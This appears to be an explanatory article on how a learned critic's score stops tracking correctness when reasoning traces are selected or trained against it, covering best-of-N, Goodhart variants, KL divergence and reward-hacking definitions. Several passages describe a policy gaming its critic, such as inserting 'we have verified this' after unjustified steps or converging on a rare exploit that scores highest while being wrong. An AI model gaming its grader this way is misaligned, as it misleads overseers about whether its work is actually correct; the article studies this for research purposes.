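# How a learned critic's score stops tracking correctness when AI reasoning is filtered or trained by it

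## The loop, the critic and the two uses of its score

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out intermediate steps before it gives a final answer. Because chance affects what it writes, the same model will often produce two different solutions to the same problem, one right and one wrong. Many systems therefore generate a batch of attempts, score each one with a second, learned model, and then keep the high scorers or train on them. The score estimates correctness, usually fairly well for the kind of attempts the second model was trained on. When a system relies heavily on the score, the scores keep rising while the share of correct answers levels off or falls. Researchers use the term "over-optimisation" for the case where the share falls.

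The policy is the model that writes the solutions. A trace is one attempt at a solution, including its steps and final answer. The critic is the learned model that scores traces. Papers also call it a verifier, reward model, judge or grader.

### One problem, five traces

Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, set out an early and still recognisable version of the loop, using 8,500 grade-school word problems. In one of them Beth bakes four batches of two dozen cookies in a week and shares them equally among 16 people. How many does each person get? There are 96 cookies, so the answer is six. Suppose a policy writes five traces for this problem and a critic gives each a score between 0 and 1, meant as the probability that the trace is correct. (The traces and scores are invented.)

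| Trace | Working | Answer | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 4 × 2 = 8 dozen; 8 × 12 = 96; 96 ÷ 16 | 6 | 0.92 |
| B | 2 dozen = 24; 4 × 24 = 96; 96 ÷ 16 | 6 | 0.81 |
| C | 4 + 2 = 6 dozen; 6 × 12 = 72; 72 ÷ 16 | 4.5 | 0.35 |
| D | 4 × 2 = 8 cookies; 8 ÷ 16 | 0.5 | 0.10 |
| E | 4 dozen = 48; 48 ÷ 16 | 3 | 0.95 |

Trace E is based on a misreading of the problem, but its arithmetic is correct and the critic scores it too high. The effect depends on how the system uses the scores. If it returns the answer from the top-scoring trace, it gives 3, which is wrong. If it adds up the scores for each answer, 6 gets 1.73 and 3 gets 0.95, so it returns 6, which is correct. A system that collects training data might keep every trace that scores above 0.5. It would then keep A, B and E, and one of those three is wrong. Reinforcement learning, which adjusts the policy so that highly rewarded outputs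 become more likely, might compare each score with the average of 0.63. It would then make traces like A, B and E more likely, with the strongest push toward E. After that update, the policy writes more traces like E, and the critic keeps scoring them at 0.95 unless someone retrains it as well.

Cobbe and colleagues built their critic by sampling 100 traces for each training problem, labelling each trace by whether it reached the right final answer, and training on those labels. At test time they sampled 100 new traces per problem and returned the one with the highest score. This improved accuracy by about as much as a 30-fold increase in model size. With their 6-billion-parameter models, accuracy rose as they sampled more traces per problem, up to 400, and then started to drop. They attributed the drop to the search finding traces that fool the critic.

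Their labels also define, somewhat crudely, what the score is supposed to track. In Beth's problem, a trace that only adds the 4 and the 2 also reaches the right answer, 6. Cobbe and colleagues counted such traces as correct and acknowledged that this lets flawed reasoning into the training data. Correctness most often means a right final answer, but some work also requires sound reasoning, and by that standard the 4 + 2 trace is wrong.

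### Kinds of critic

The critic in that experiment was an outcome reward model, which learns from final answers and scores the whole trace. A process reward model scores each step, given the problem and the steps so far. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes human annotation as the most direct way to get step labels, but an expensive one. Math-Shepherd, a system explained in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026), gets them more cheaply by stopping a trace after some step, having a model finish it many times, and recording how often the result matches the known answer. If nine of ten continuations from "4 × 2 = 8 dozen" reach 6, that step gets 0.9. This label measures how promising a step is, which is close to, but not the same as, whether the step is valid.

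A language model acting as judge reads the trace and gives a verdict, often after writing its own analysis. Developers can turn the verdict into a graded score by comparing the judge's probabilities for "yes" and "no". A rubric grader breaks the question into criteria and scores each one, which suits tasks with no single right answer, such as medical advice or essay writing.

A probe is a small model that reads the policy's internal activations, the numbers the policy computes as it writes, instead of the text. *HSRM* (Li and Zhu, 2026) trained a probe with about 2 million parameters on activations from the end of each reasoning step. The probe matched or beat a 55-million-parameter text critic at picking the best of eight traces in 15 of 16 combinations of policy and benchmark, though a 7-billion-parameter process reward model still did better on the harder mathematics. Many of the best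 probes in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right* (2025) were linear, meaning that they predicted whether an answer was correct from a weighted sum of activations.

None of these critics has to solve the problem to score traces accurately. Cobbe and colleagues found that a critic much smaller than the policy still helped a good deal, and they suspected that it often relied on coarse heuristics. Such heuristics can work on typical traces but fail on unusual ones.

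Exact checks instead follow fixed procedures that anyone can inspect. Answer matching extracts the final answer and compares it with a reference, execution runs a program against a set of tests, and a proof assistant such as Lean checks a formal proof line by line. These checks still make mistakes. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi (2026) give the example of a string comparison that rejects "0.5" because the reference is "1/2". They also cite an attack on a software-repair benchmark in which a known-incorrect patch could pass the tests on 28.5% of the sampled tasks. Even Lean certifies only the formal statement, which may not match the intended problem. In *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) conclude that correctness in a dataset is always relative to the checker, and want every release to report the checker and version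 used.

The bigger limitation of exact checks is that they need something to check against. When someone asks a new question, there is no answer key, so the system cannot choose among its own traces by comparing their answers with the correct one. Many tasks have no answer key at all; Yang and colleagues mention creative writing, open-ended questions and complex interactions with software. In these settings, a learned critic often provides the only score a system has.

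### Gates and weights

A gate is a use of the score that keeps or discards a trace. A weight is a use that sets how much a trace counts. (Formally a gate is a weight that can only be 0 or 1, but the two behave differently enough to deserve separate names.)

The simplest gate is best-of-N, in which the policy generates N traces and the system returns the one with the highest score. Search applies the gate within a trace. In beam search, for instance, the critic scores partial solutions after each step, and the system extends only the best few. *One-Token Verification for Reasoning Correctness Estimation* (Zhuang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) similarly uses a learned score to abandon unpromising traces before they finish, and reports cutting the generated text by up to 90%. Trace filtering applies the gate before training, so that the policy learns only from traces that score above some threshold.

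The score is used as a weight in voting and in reinforcement learning. Plain majority voting returns the most common final answer, while weighted voting counts each trace in proportion to its score or to some increasing function of it. In reinforcement learning, the score is the reward and determines the size and direction of each trace's contribution to the update.

Some systems use the score both to filter traces and to weight their votes. *Deep Think with Confidence* (2025) uses the policy's own confidence as the score, with no separate critic. It keeps either the top 10% or the top 90% of traces by confidence, then weights each remaining trace's vote by its confidence. Keeping 10% helps when only a few traces are reliable, but a few confidently wrong traces can then decide the vote. Keeping 90% preserves more variety.

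A single overrated trace can make best-of-N pick a wrong answer, as trace E did. Weighted voting dilutes such a trace, but a wrong answer can still win if enough traces give it. If seven traces for Beth's problem say 3 and score 0.4 each, while three say 6 and score 0.9 each, 3 wins the vote by 2.8 to 2.7. Sampling more traces may not fix this, because it only makes the vote reflect more closely how often the policy gives each answer. *Best-of-Majority* (2025) proves that, in the worst case, weighted voting keeps falling short of the best answer however many traces the policy writes, even when the scores are exactly right.

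Gates and weights can each be used with or without changing the policy. Best-of-N, search and voting leave the policy unchanged, so a mistake by the critic affects only one answer. Filtering training data and rewarding traces change the policy, so the mistake also shows up in what the policy writes later.

### How many accepted traces are correct?

Two rates describe how a gate errs. The true-positive rate is the share of correct traces that the critic accepts, and the false-positive rate is the share of wrong traces that it accepts. Users of the system care about the share of accepted traces that are correct, which depends on both rates and on how often the policy produces correct traces before filtering.

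Suppose a critic with a true-positive rate of 90% and a false-positive rate of 10% judges 100 traces, 30 of them correct. It accepts 27 correct traces and 7 wrong ones, so 79% of the accepted traces are correct. If the false-positive rate rises to 50% and nothing else changes, the critic accepts the same 27 correct traces and 35 wrong ones. The acceptance rate rises from 34% to 62%, but the share of accepted traces that are correct falls to 44%. Anyone who watched only the acceptance rate might mistake its rise for progress. The score–truth gap, which is the acceptance rate minus the true rate of correct traces, grows from 4 to 32 percentage points.

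On harder problems, a smaller share of the accepted traces is correct, even if the critic hasn't changed. If only 5 traces in 100 are correct, the original critic, with its 10% false-positive rate, accepts an average of 4.5 correct traces and 9.5 wrong ones, so about 32% of the accepted traces are correct.

Gupta and Joshi collect error rates that other researchers have measured. The table applies some of these rates to the same mix of 30 correct and 70 wrong traces.

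| Checker | True-positive rate | False-positive rate | Accepted | Correct among accepted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Example above | 90% | 10% | 34% | 79% |
| Example with more false positives | 90% | 50% | 62% | 44% |
| Rule-based answer checker, competition mathematics | 89.6% | 0% | 27% | 100% |
| Language model as critic, same benchmark | 83.8% | 33.6% | 49% | 52% |
| AceMath-7B-RM, a mathematics reward model | 60.8% | 2.0% | 20% | 93% |

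The language model in the fourth row improves the mix from 30% correct to about 52%, which is useful but far from verification. AceMath-7B-RM errs in the opposite direction, rejecting almost two in five correct traces while passing few wrong ones. Its figures may be too favorable because researchers made the wrong traces by artificially corrupting data. Any critic's false-positive rate depends on the wrong traces it is given, so a measured rate may no longer hold once stronger selection or training the policy changes those traces.

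### Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart noticed something similar in monetary policy. In the early 1970s central banks began to use monetary targets to control inflation. Each country picked the measure of the money supply that had so far had the most stable relationship with nominal incomes. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, and according to Goodhart's account, reposted as *Goodhart's law* (2018), the breakdown seemed most extreme for the measures chosen as targets. At a conference in Sydney that year, Goodhart remarked that a pattern in past statistics "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" by someone trying to use it for control. The Reserve Bank of Australia, which published the proceedings, identifies the paper "Problems of Monetary Management: The U.K. Experience" as the first to mention Goodhart's law.

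Goodhart meant his law as a humorous throwaway line, based on limited observation and no deeper analysis. It caught on anyway, mostly in the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's 1997 wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) applied Goodhart's law to learned critics in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, writing that optimising an imperfect proxy too far can hurt true performance. The parallel with the central banks is fairly close, because developers also pick a critic whose scores agreed with correctness on past data and then optimise for high scores. But the law as Goodhart stated it is a saying that gives no mechanism (later writers have distinguished four) and no indication of how much optimisation is too much.

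### Measuring the pressure

The usual measure of how much a policy has been optimised is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between its output distributions before and after optimisation. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* uses this measure. To calculate it, one draws many traces from the new distribution and averages the logarithm of how many times more likely each trace is under the new distribution than under the original. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. The divergence is zero if the distribution has not changed.

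For a gate the calculation is short. Suppose the system draws traces until the critic accepts one, and that the critic accepts a fraction *a* of the policy's traces. Rejected traces now have probability zero, and every accepted trace is 1/*a* times as likely as before. The logarithm is the same for every trace that can come out, so the average is simply

KL = log(1/*a*).

Best-of-N takes one more step. Rank all the traces the policy could write by score, and let *u* be the position of a trace in that ranking, from 0 at the bottom to 1 at the top. An ordinary sample is equally likely to land anywhere. The best of N samples lands at *u* with density N*u*^(N−1), so that expression is also the factor by which a trace has become more likely. The average of log *u* under this density is −1/N, and therefore

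KL = log N + (N − 1) × (−1/N) = log N − (N − 1)/N.

Accepting only the top-scoring 1 trace in 100 gives a KL divergence of log 100, or 4.6 nats, from the unfiltered distribution. Best-of-100 gives 3.6 nats. The difference arises because every trace the gate accepts is from the top 1% of the ranking, whereas the best of 100 random draws is in that group only about 63% of the time.

The best-of-N formula assumes that scores never tie. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that in general the formula gives only an upper bound. Their example is a model with two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. However large N gets, best-of-N can at most pick the better output every time, so its KL divergence from the original model never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit. The formula is nearly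 exact when the policy rarely writes the same thing twice. That is a reasonable assumption for long traces but not for short final answers, so a figure in nats should be labelled with which of the two it refers to.

KL divergence measures how far the output has moved, but not whether the move was an improvement. In the worked example, the gate with a 10% false-positive rate accepts 34% of traces and applies 1.1 nats of pressure. The leakier gate applies only 0.5 nats and gives a worse result. If 30% of a policy's traces are correct, a perfect gate raises that to 100% by applying log(1/0.3), or 1.2 nats, which is the most pressure that selecting for correctness can use. Best-of-100 on the same problem applies 3.6 nats, so at least 2.4 of them come from choosing among traces that are equally correct or equally wrong, based on whatever else affects the critic's score.

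Reinforcement learning can go much further than best-of-N. OpenAI reports that in tasks such as summarisation, reinforcement learning could typically reach about 10 nats before true quality began to fall. Best-of-N would need around 60,000 samples per question to get that far. OpenAI adds that nats are not equivalent across methods, because when the number of nats is small, best-of-N produces more improvement per nat than reinforcement learning does.

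## Why selecting by a score inflates the score

A critic's scores can be right on average for every trace and still be too high for the traces a system keeps. The system keeps traces that scored well, and some of them scored well only because the critic's errors raised their scores. If the errors are small and random, selection still improves the answers, but by less than the scores would imply. The answers start to get worse when some errors are enormous, or when the largest errors raise the scores of wrong traces.

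### Four variants of Goodhart's law

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial variants of the law. Its examples include wind speeds and school tests, but all four variants can arise when a critic scores reasoning.

In the regressional variant, the score equals quality plus noise, so selecting for high scores also selects for noise that happens to raise the score. Trace E in the cookie problem, which misread the question and still scored 0.95, could be a case of this. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting basketball players on height alone, though height correlates only imperfectly with ability.

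The extremal variant occurs when selection reaches traces unlike those in the critic's training data. Suppose that among solutions of five to fifteen lines, the longer ones are more often correct because careless solutions skip steps. A critic trained on these solutions may learn to reward length. This works for solutions in that range, but when a system samples thousands of traces, the highest-scoring one may be a five-page ramble whose length no longer indicates correctness. *Embedded Agency* compares regressional error to interpolation and extremal error to extrapolation, and describes extremal error as harder to anticipate because behaviour changes sharply.

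Causal Goodhart involves a change in how traces are produced. Correct traces might often end with a check of the answer, because a policy that has solved a problem properly can easily check its answer. The check is then a fair sign of correctness. If a developer tells the policy to end every trace with a check, scores rise, but the policy solves no more problems than before.

The adversarial variant requires a second agent, with its own aims, that responds to the metric. A policy that has learned what a critic rewards may write "we have verified this" after a step it cannot justify. Manheim and Garrabrant also include "cobra effects" in this variant, named after a story, possibly untrue, that British authorities in India paid for dead cobras and people began breeding them. Reinforcement learning against a critic has a similar structure, since the developer rewards a high score, which the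 policy can get without reasoning correctly.

Regressional and extremal Goodhart require only selection, so they can affect best-of-N even if the policy never changes. Causal Goodhart requires an intervention, though a new prompt is enough. Adversarial Goodhart requires a policy that learns, but a policy that is frozen during best-of-N may have been trained earlier against a similar critic. Best-of-N then chooses among traces that already exploit the earlier critic's mistakes.

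### Random error

The regressional case has a short derivation. Let

score = quality + error,

where quality and error are independent and each follows a standard normal distribution, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The score then has a standard deviation of √2, or 1.41. The highest of 100 draws from a standard normal distribution averages 2.51, so the winner of best-of-100 has an expected score of 1.41 × 2.51 = 3.55.

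Quality and error have the same distribution and are added with equal weight, so each accounts for half of any given sum on average. The winner's expected quality and expected error are therefore both 1.77.

| Traces sampled | Winner's expected score | Winner's expected quality | Expected quality with a perfect critic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
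| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.24 |

The gap between score and quality widens with every row, but quality keeps rising. If quality and error have different variances, the share of the score that reflects quality is Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error)). Halving the typical size of the error raises that share from 50% to 80%.

Decision analysts call this effect the optimizer's curse, a name from Smith and Winkler's 2006 paper *The Optimizer's Curse*. The paper considers someone who estimates the value of several options without bias and picks the one with the highest estimate. If three options are equally good and the estimates have independent normal errors with a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate is too high by 0.85 on average. With ten options, it is too high by 1.54 on average.

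*Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) proves that the curse does not depend on normal distributions. The winner's estimate is at least as high as the truly best option's estimate, while its true value is no higher. The winner's overestimate is therefore at least as large as the best option's, which averages zero because the estimates are unbiased.

Disappointment is greatest when the options are equally good, because only error separates their scores. For a critic, this happens when every trace on a problem is wrong, so the winner may score far above the rest and be no better. Disappointment shrinks as the options' true values move apart. In a correction, Smith and Winkler (2007) replaced the numbers they had given for this, but the pattern held. Disappointment also shrinks when the options share their errors. A critic that overrates every trace on a problem by the same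 amount still picks the right winner, though its scores are too high.

Smith and Winkler's Bayesian remedy treats each estimate as noisy and pulls it back toward the value expected beforehand. In the example above, this halves every score, which corrects the winner's from 3.55 to 1.77, but the same trace still wins. Shrinking the scores can change the choice only if the critic's scores are noisier for some traces than for others, because noisier scores shrink more.

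### How a rare mistake produces a turning point

A very small systematic error can explain why Cobbe and colleagues saw accuracy fall after 400 samples, which random error of this well-behaved kind cannot. Suppose 1 trace in 1,000 is wrong but contains something that makes the critic score it above everything else. Best-of-N returns such a trace whenever the batch contains one, which happens with probability 1 − 0.999^N. That is 1% at N = 10, 9.5% at N = 100 and 63% at N = 1,000.

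Now suppose 30% of the policy's traces are correct and, apart from the rare exploit, the critic always ranks correct traces above wrong ones. Best-of-N then succeeds if the batch contains at least one correct trace and no exploit, so its accuracy is 0.999^N − 0.699^N.

| Traces sampled | Chance of returning the exploit | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.1% | 30% |
| 10 | 1.0% | 96% |
| 16 | 1.6% | 98% |
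| 100 | 9.5% | 90% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 37% |

Accuracy peaks at about 16 samples. By about 1,200 samples, best-of-N does worse than returning a single trace unchecked, even though the selected trace's average score keeps rising. The best N depends on the problem. If only 5% of traces are correct, accuracy peaks at about 77 samples.

An ordinary test of the critic might not reveal any of this, because the exploit appears in only 1 in 700 wrong traces, and a test on 500 wrong traces would miss it about half the time. Best-of-1,000 selects for the exploit on every question. In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) prove more generally that best-of-N with an imperfect critic eventually gets worse as N grows.

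### Large errors and the KL penalty

Random errors can also cause a decline if they are sometimes large enough. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, again write the score as quality plus error, and find that what happens as optimisation approaches its limit depends on the tail of the error distribution. As errors get larger, they become rarer at least exponentially fast in a light-tailed distribution, such as the normal, and more slowly in a heavy-tailed one. Under a power law, for example, an error ten times as large might be only a thousand times as rare.

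Suppose a gate accepts traces that score above a threshold, and the score's error is independent of the trace's quality. If the error is heavy-tailed and quality has a sufficiently lighter tail, raising the threshold eventually brings the average quality of accepted traces back to that of unfiltered ones. This happens because a very high score almost always comes from a huge error, so it carries no information about quality. If the error's tail instead falls off faster than any exponential and quality has no upper limit, the average quality of accepted traces grows without bound as the threshold rises.

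In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) call Goodhart's law weak when over-optimising a measure is useless for the true goal, and strong when it is harmful. They prove that which one applies depends on the tail of the distribution of the discrepancy between the measure and the true goal.

Developers who train with reinforcement learning often subtract a KL penalty from the reward to keep the policy near its starting point, where the critic is more reliable. Kwa and colleagues prove that this penalty can fail when scores are heavy-tailed. Suppose the policy moves a small probability *p* onto traces that score above some high value *t*, and that the starting policy wrote such traces with probability *q*. This adds at least about *pt* to the average score and roughly *p* log(*p*/*q*) nats to the KL divergence. If *p* = 1/*t*, the gain in score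 stays at about 1 or more as *t* grows.

With a heavy tail such as *q* = 1/*t*³, the KL divergence required is 2 log(*t*)/*t*. That is 0.014 nats at *t* = 1,000 and 0.00003 nats at *t* = 1,000,000, so it approaches zero as the errors become more extreme. With a normal tail, *q* is roughly e^(−*t*²/2) and the same gain requires about *t*/2 nats, which grows as the errors become more extreme. Under heavy tails, some policy can therefore reach any average score within any KL limit, while its quality stays close to where it began. This half of the argument does not require error and quality to be independent. It proves only that such policies exist, and Kwa and colleagues expect that whether training finds one will depend on the details.

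The theoretical result is better when error and quality are both light-tailed. If they are also independent and quality has no upper limit, weakening the KL penalty raises quality without limit.

Kwa and colleagues then looked for heavy tails in the scores of two open reward models. The larger model, with 7 billion parameters, scored 16,000 chatbot responses, and these scores were close to normally distributed, though its scores for random strings of tokens were harder to classify. They also searched for token sequences with extreme scores but found none worth exploiting. A policy that wrote the highest-scoring sequence 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13 nats from the original model, and its average score would rise by only about 0.02.

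If critics are light-tailed, their scores should be safe to optimise, yet other experiments show quality falling. Kwa and colleagues think the likeliest explanation is that error and quality are not independent. They give an example in which the critic is unbiased at every level of quality and never makes heavy-tailed errors, but errs only on middling traces, those within one standard deviation of the mean. The highest scores then go to middling traces with lucky errors. However strict the gate, the average quality of what it accepts does not grow without limit. (They put the limit at 0, the starting average. Working the example through gives 1, the top of the middling range, which leaves their point intact.)

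For reasoning traces, dependence seems a bigger worry than heavy tails. Many critics give scores between 0 and 1, and a bounded score cannot have a heavy tail. Correctness is also bounded, so the guarantee of unlimited quality does not apply. The rare exploit described above needs to score only slightly higher than the rest to drive accuracy to zero, because every trace that contains it is wrong.

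### Measuring over-optimisation

Gao and colleagues made the foundational measurement in 2022. Tracking how true quality rises and then falls would have taken a great many human judgments, so they used a learned critic instead. They treated the scores of this "gold" critic, which had 6 billion parameters, as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, kept 10% of the pairs for testing, and trained smaller critics, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the rest. Then they optimised policies against one of the smaller critics and measured how the gold score changed.

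The gold score rose and later fell, with both best-of-N and reinforcement learning. Writing *d* for the square root of the KL divergence and *R* for the gain in gold score, they fitted two curves:

best-of-N: *R* = *d*(α − β*d*)

reinforcement learning: *R* = *d*(α − β log *d*)

The coefficients α and β differ between the two methods and depend on the critic. Roughly, α sets how fast quality improves at first, and β sets how strongly the curve bends down.

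The normal model gives a natural explanation for the square root. The best of N normal draws grows roughly as √(2 log N), and the KL divergence of best-of-N is roughly log N, so the winner's score rises almost in a straight line with *d*, while its quality follows a shallower line. Gao and colleagues therefore interpret the difference between the slope of the small critic's score and α as regressional Goodhart. Regressional error of this kind never makes quality fall, so they attribute the bend mainly to extremal Goodhart.

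The curves also imply how far optimization can go past the peak in gold score before the whole gain is lost. For best-of-N, the gold score peaks at *d* = α/(2β), and the gain is gone at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence. For reinforcement learning, the gain is gone at about 7.4 times the KL divergence at the peak.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using data up to N = 1,000 (about 6 nats), then used it to predict the results at N = 60,000 (about 10 nats), and the prediction held. The reinforcement-learning formula is less reliable at the start of training because its slope is infinite at zero.

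Larger critics gave better results. β fell smoothly as the critic grew, and for reinforcement learning α hardly changed, so early gains were about the same with any critic but continued for longer with a large one. More data helped too, although critics trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance. Policy size mattered less than one might expect. A policy with 6 billion parameters started out better than one with 1.2 billion and improved less, but both reached their best performance at nearly the same KL divergence.

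Adding a KL penalty did not raise the policy's gold score at a given KL divergence. The penalty acted like stopping training early, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings. Best-of-N and reinforcement learning differ in how much they improve per nat of KL divergence, but their curves looked more alike when plotted against the small critic's score. Reinforcement learning reached the higher peak.

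The main weakness is the gold critic, which had learned human preferences among responses to general instructions. The curves therefore describe how one learned critic diverges from another. They don't measure whether reasoning is correct, and they leave out any error the two critics share. Gao and colleagues also thought their policies were too weak for adversarial Goodhart and cautioned that the curves might not hold for stronger ones.

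Later work agrees with the general account but revises parts of it. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) varied the number of comparisons used to train the critic from 600 to 300,000 and recorded the highest gold score that best-of-N reached, with N up to 8,192. This peak grew as the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, as the paper's theory predicts. A plain logarithm fits almost as well (R² of 0.990 against 0.992), so the exact form is unsettled, but extra data brings sharply diminishing returns on either curve.

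Less is known about generative critics, which write out a judgment as text. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) plots gold scores against KL for several sizes of policy and critic but does not fit a law. Some of its recorded KL values are negative, which is impossible for a true KL divergence.

The extremal explanation is still the usual one. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) also attributes the breakdown to outputs that were scarce in the critic's training data. This fits the dependence that Kwa and colleagues suspect, since unfamiliar traces can be both worse and overrated.

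### When does a policy count as hacking the critic?

Researchers call it reward hacking when a policy scores well but does badly on the true goal. Formal definitions differ on which critics make it possible.

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022), Skalse, Howe and colleagues call a critic hackable on a set of policies if one policy in the set has a higher average score than another but lower average quality. They prove that, on the set of all policies, including every random mixture of behaviours, the only unhackable critics are those that rank every policy exactly as true quality does and those that give all policies the same average score. The same result holds when the set is limited to policies with near-maximal scores.

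Finite sets of policies allow other unhackable critics. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) found that this second theorem needs an extra condition to exclude a degenerate case. It also extended the impossibility result to errors in a learned model of the environment. Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict" and stress that a hackable critic does not necessarily lead to hacking.

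*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) requires a critic's scores to correlate positively with true quality on the output of some base policy, such as the model before training, because this correlation is the reason to trust the critic. Hacking occurs if a policy optimised for the score has lower true quality than the base policy, and the critic is hackable if this happens at the highest attainable score. In the paper's traffic simulation, average speed correlates with short commutes under normal driving. Cars trained to maximise average speed blocked the on-ramps, which kept the highway clear but made commutes far longer. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes the *Correlated Proxies* definition as the less strict of the two.

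Laidlaw and colleagues also prove a limit on the damage. Let *r* be the correlation under the base policy, and measure gains in standard deviations under that policy. Then

gain in quality ≥ (1/*r*) × (gain in score − √((1 − *r*²) × χ²)).

The χ² divergence penalises a policy much more heavily than KL does for outputs that the base policy almost never produces.

The rare exploit shows that correctness can collapse even when the critic's score correlates highly with it. Suppose the critic scores correct traces 0.9, ordinary wrong traces 0.1 and the exploit 1.0. The correlation with correctness is 0.997. A policy that writes only the exploit has a χ² of 999, for which the formula gives a maximum loss of 0.66 standard deviations. The actual loss, from 30% correct to none, is 0.65. This critic is hackable under both definitions.

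A critic can rank every proof correctly and still be hackable by Skalse and colleagues' definition, if it gives some proofs the wrong score. Suppose a complete proof has quality 1, a sound but unfinished one 0.6 and a wrong one 0, and the critic scores them 1, 0.3 and 0. Best-of-N does as well with this critic as with a perfect one, because only the order matters. But a policy that always writes unfinished proofs has higher average quality than one whose proofs are complete half the time and wrong otherwise, 0.6 against 0.5, and a lower average score, 0.3 against 0.5.

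Under Laidlaw and colleagues' definition, whether the critic is hackable depends on what the policy can learn. If the policy can learn to write complete proofs every time, the best behaviour gets the highest score and the critic is not hackable. If bold attempts keep failing half the time, the policy that is always bold gets the highest score. Training a base policy that is cautious on 80% of attempts would then raise the average score from 0.34 to 0.5 and lower quality from 0.58 to 0.5, which is hacking. A ranking is enough for choosing among finished traces, but training on average scores also depends on the actual score values.

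Over-optimisation can begin well before hacking in Laidlaw and colleagues' sense. In the rare-exploit example, accuracy starts to fall after about 16 samples, but it doesn't drop below 30%, the policy's accuracy without selection, until after about 1,200.

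## The critic as a gate on answers

When a system uses a critic only to choose its answer, each mistake by the critic can spoil at most one answer. How often that happens depends on the procedure. Best-of-N uses one set of scores per answer, while step-by-step search uses the critic at every step.

### Retrying until the critic accepts

The simplest procedure is to keep trying:

1. The policy writes a trace.
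2. The critic scores it.
3. If the score clears a threshold, the system returns the trace. Otherwise it discards the trace and goes back to step 1.

If the critic wrongly rejects a trace, the system tries again, but if it wrongly accepts one, the process stops with a wrong answer. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) pointed out in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* that these wrong acceptances limit accuracy, whatever the computing budget. More attempts make the critic more likely to accept some trace, but they don't make an accepted trace more likely to be correct. Accuracy on a problem therefore can't exceed the critic's precision on it, which is the share of accepted traces that are correct.

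Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ROC-n-reroll*, write it as

accuracy = T*p* / (T*p* + F(1 − *p*)),

where *p* is the share of the policy's traces on this problem that are correct, T is the critic's true-positive rate and F is its false-positive rate. The average number of attempts is 1 / (T*p* + F(1 − *p*)). Put another way, the critic multiplies the policy's odds of being right by T/F.

When the critic from the earlier example, with T = 90% and F = 10%, accepts a trace, the odds that the trace is correct are nine times higher than before. On an easy problem, where 60% of traces are correct, the odds rise from 3 to 2 to 27 to 2, which gives 93% accuracy after an average of 1.7 attempts. On a hard problem, where 2% are correct, the odds rise from 1 to 49 to 9 to 49. Accuracy is then 15.5%, almost eight times what it was, after an average of 8.6 attempts, but more than five in six returned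 answers are still wrong.

Most systems give up after some number of attempts, N. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) gives the resulting accuracy as the ceiling multiplied by 1 − (1 − *s*)^N, where *s* is the share of traces the critic accepts. The table compares this with the accuracy a perfect critic would achieve, which is the chance that the policy writes at least one correct trace in N attempts.

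| Attempts allowed | Easy problem | Easy, perfect critic | Hard problem | Hard, perfect critic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 54% | 60% | 1.8% | 2% |
| 5 | 92% | 99% | 7% | 10% |
| 10 | 93% | 99.99% | 11% | 18% |
| 50 | 93% | 100% | 15.5% | 64% |
| No limit | 93% | 100% | 15.5% | 100% |

For the hard problem to reach 93%, the critic's false-positive rate there would have to fall from 10% to about 0.14%.

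Stroebl and colleagues tested the ceiling on two sets of programming tasks, HumanEval and MBPP. They used each benchmark's ordinary unit tests as the checker and a larger set of hidden tests to judge whether programs were actually correct. Programs that passed the ordinary tests were wrong more often when they came from weaker models. Even with unlimited retries, some weak models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o, a strong model at the time.

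Iyengar's results on the same benchmark are compatible with this finding, although they look like the opposite. The share of wrong programs that passed the ordinary HumanEval tests rose with the model's ability, from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. This is because a strong model makes fewer mistakes, but subtler ones. As an invented example, suppose the weak model is right 10% of the time, the strong one is right 90% of the time, and every correct program passes. At Iyengar's rates, 88% of the weak model's accepted programs would be correct, compared with 97% of the strong model's.

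Stroebl and colleagues also penalized wrong answers, since a subtle bug can be worse than no program. The best number of attempts was then often below ten, and sometimes zero, even with free computing. The example above shows why. Suppose half the problems are easy and half are hard, and a correct answer earns 1 point while a wrong one loses 1. The critic accepts an answer to most of the easy problems within a few attempts, so later acceptances come mostly from hard problems, where accepted answers are usually wrong. The average score peaks at 0.29 points per problem with a limit of three attempts and drops to 0.09 if the system keeps trying until the critic accepts an answer.

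### Taking the best of N

When N is large, best-of-N selects an answer from the very top of the critic's scale, so the critic's errors there matter far more than its average error rate.

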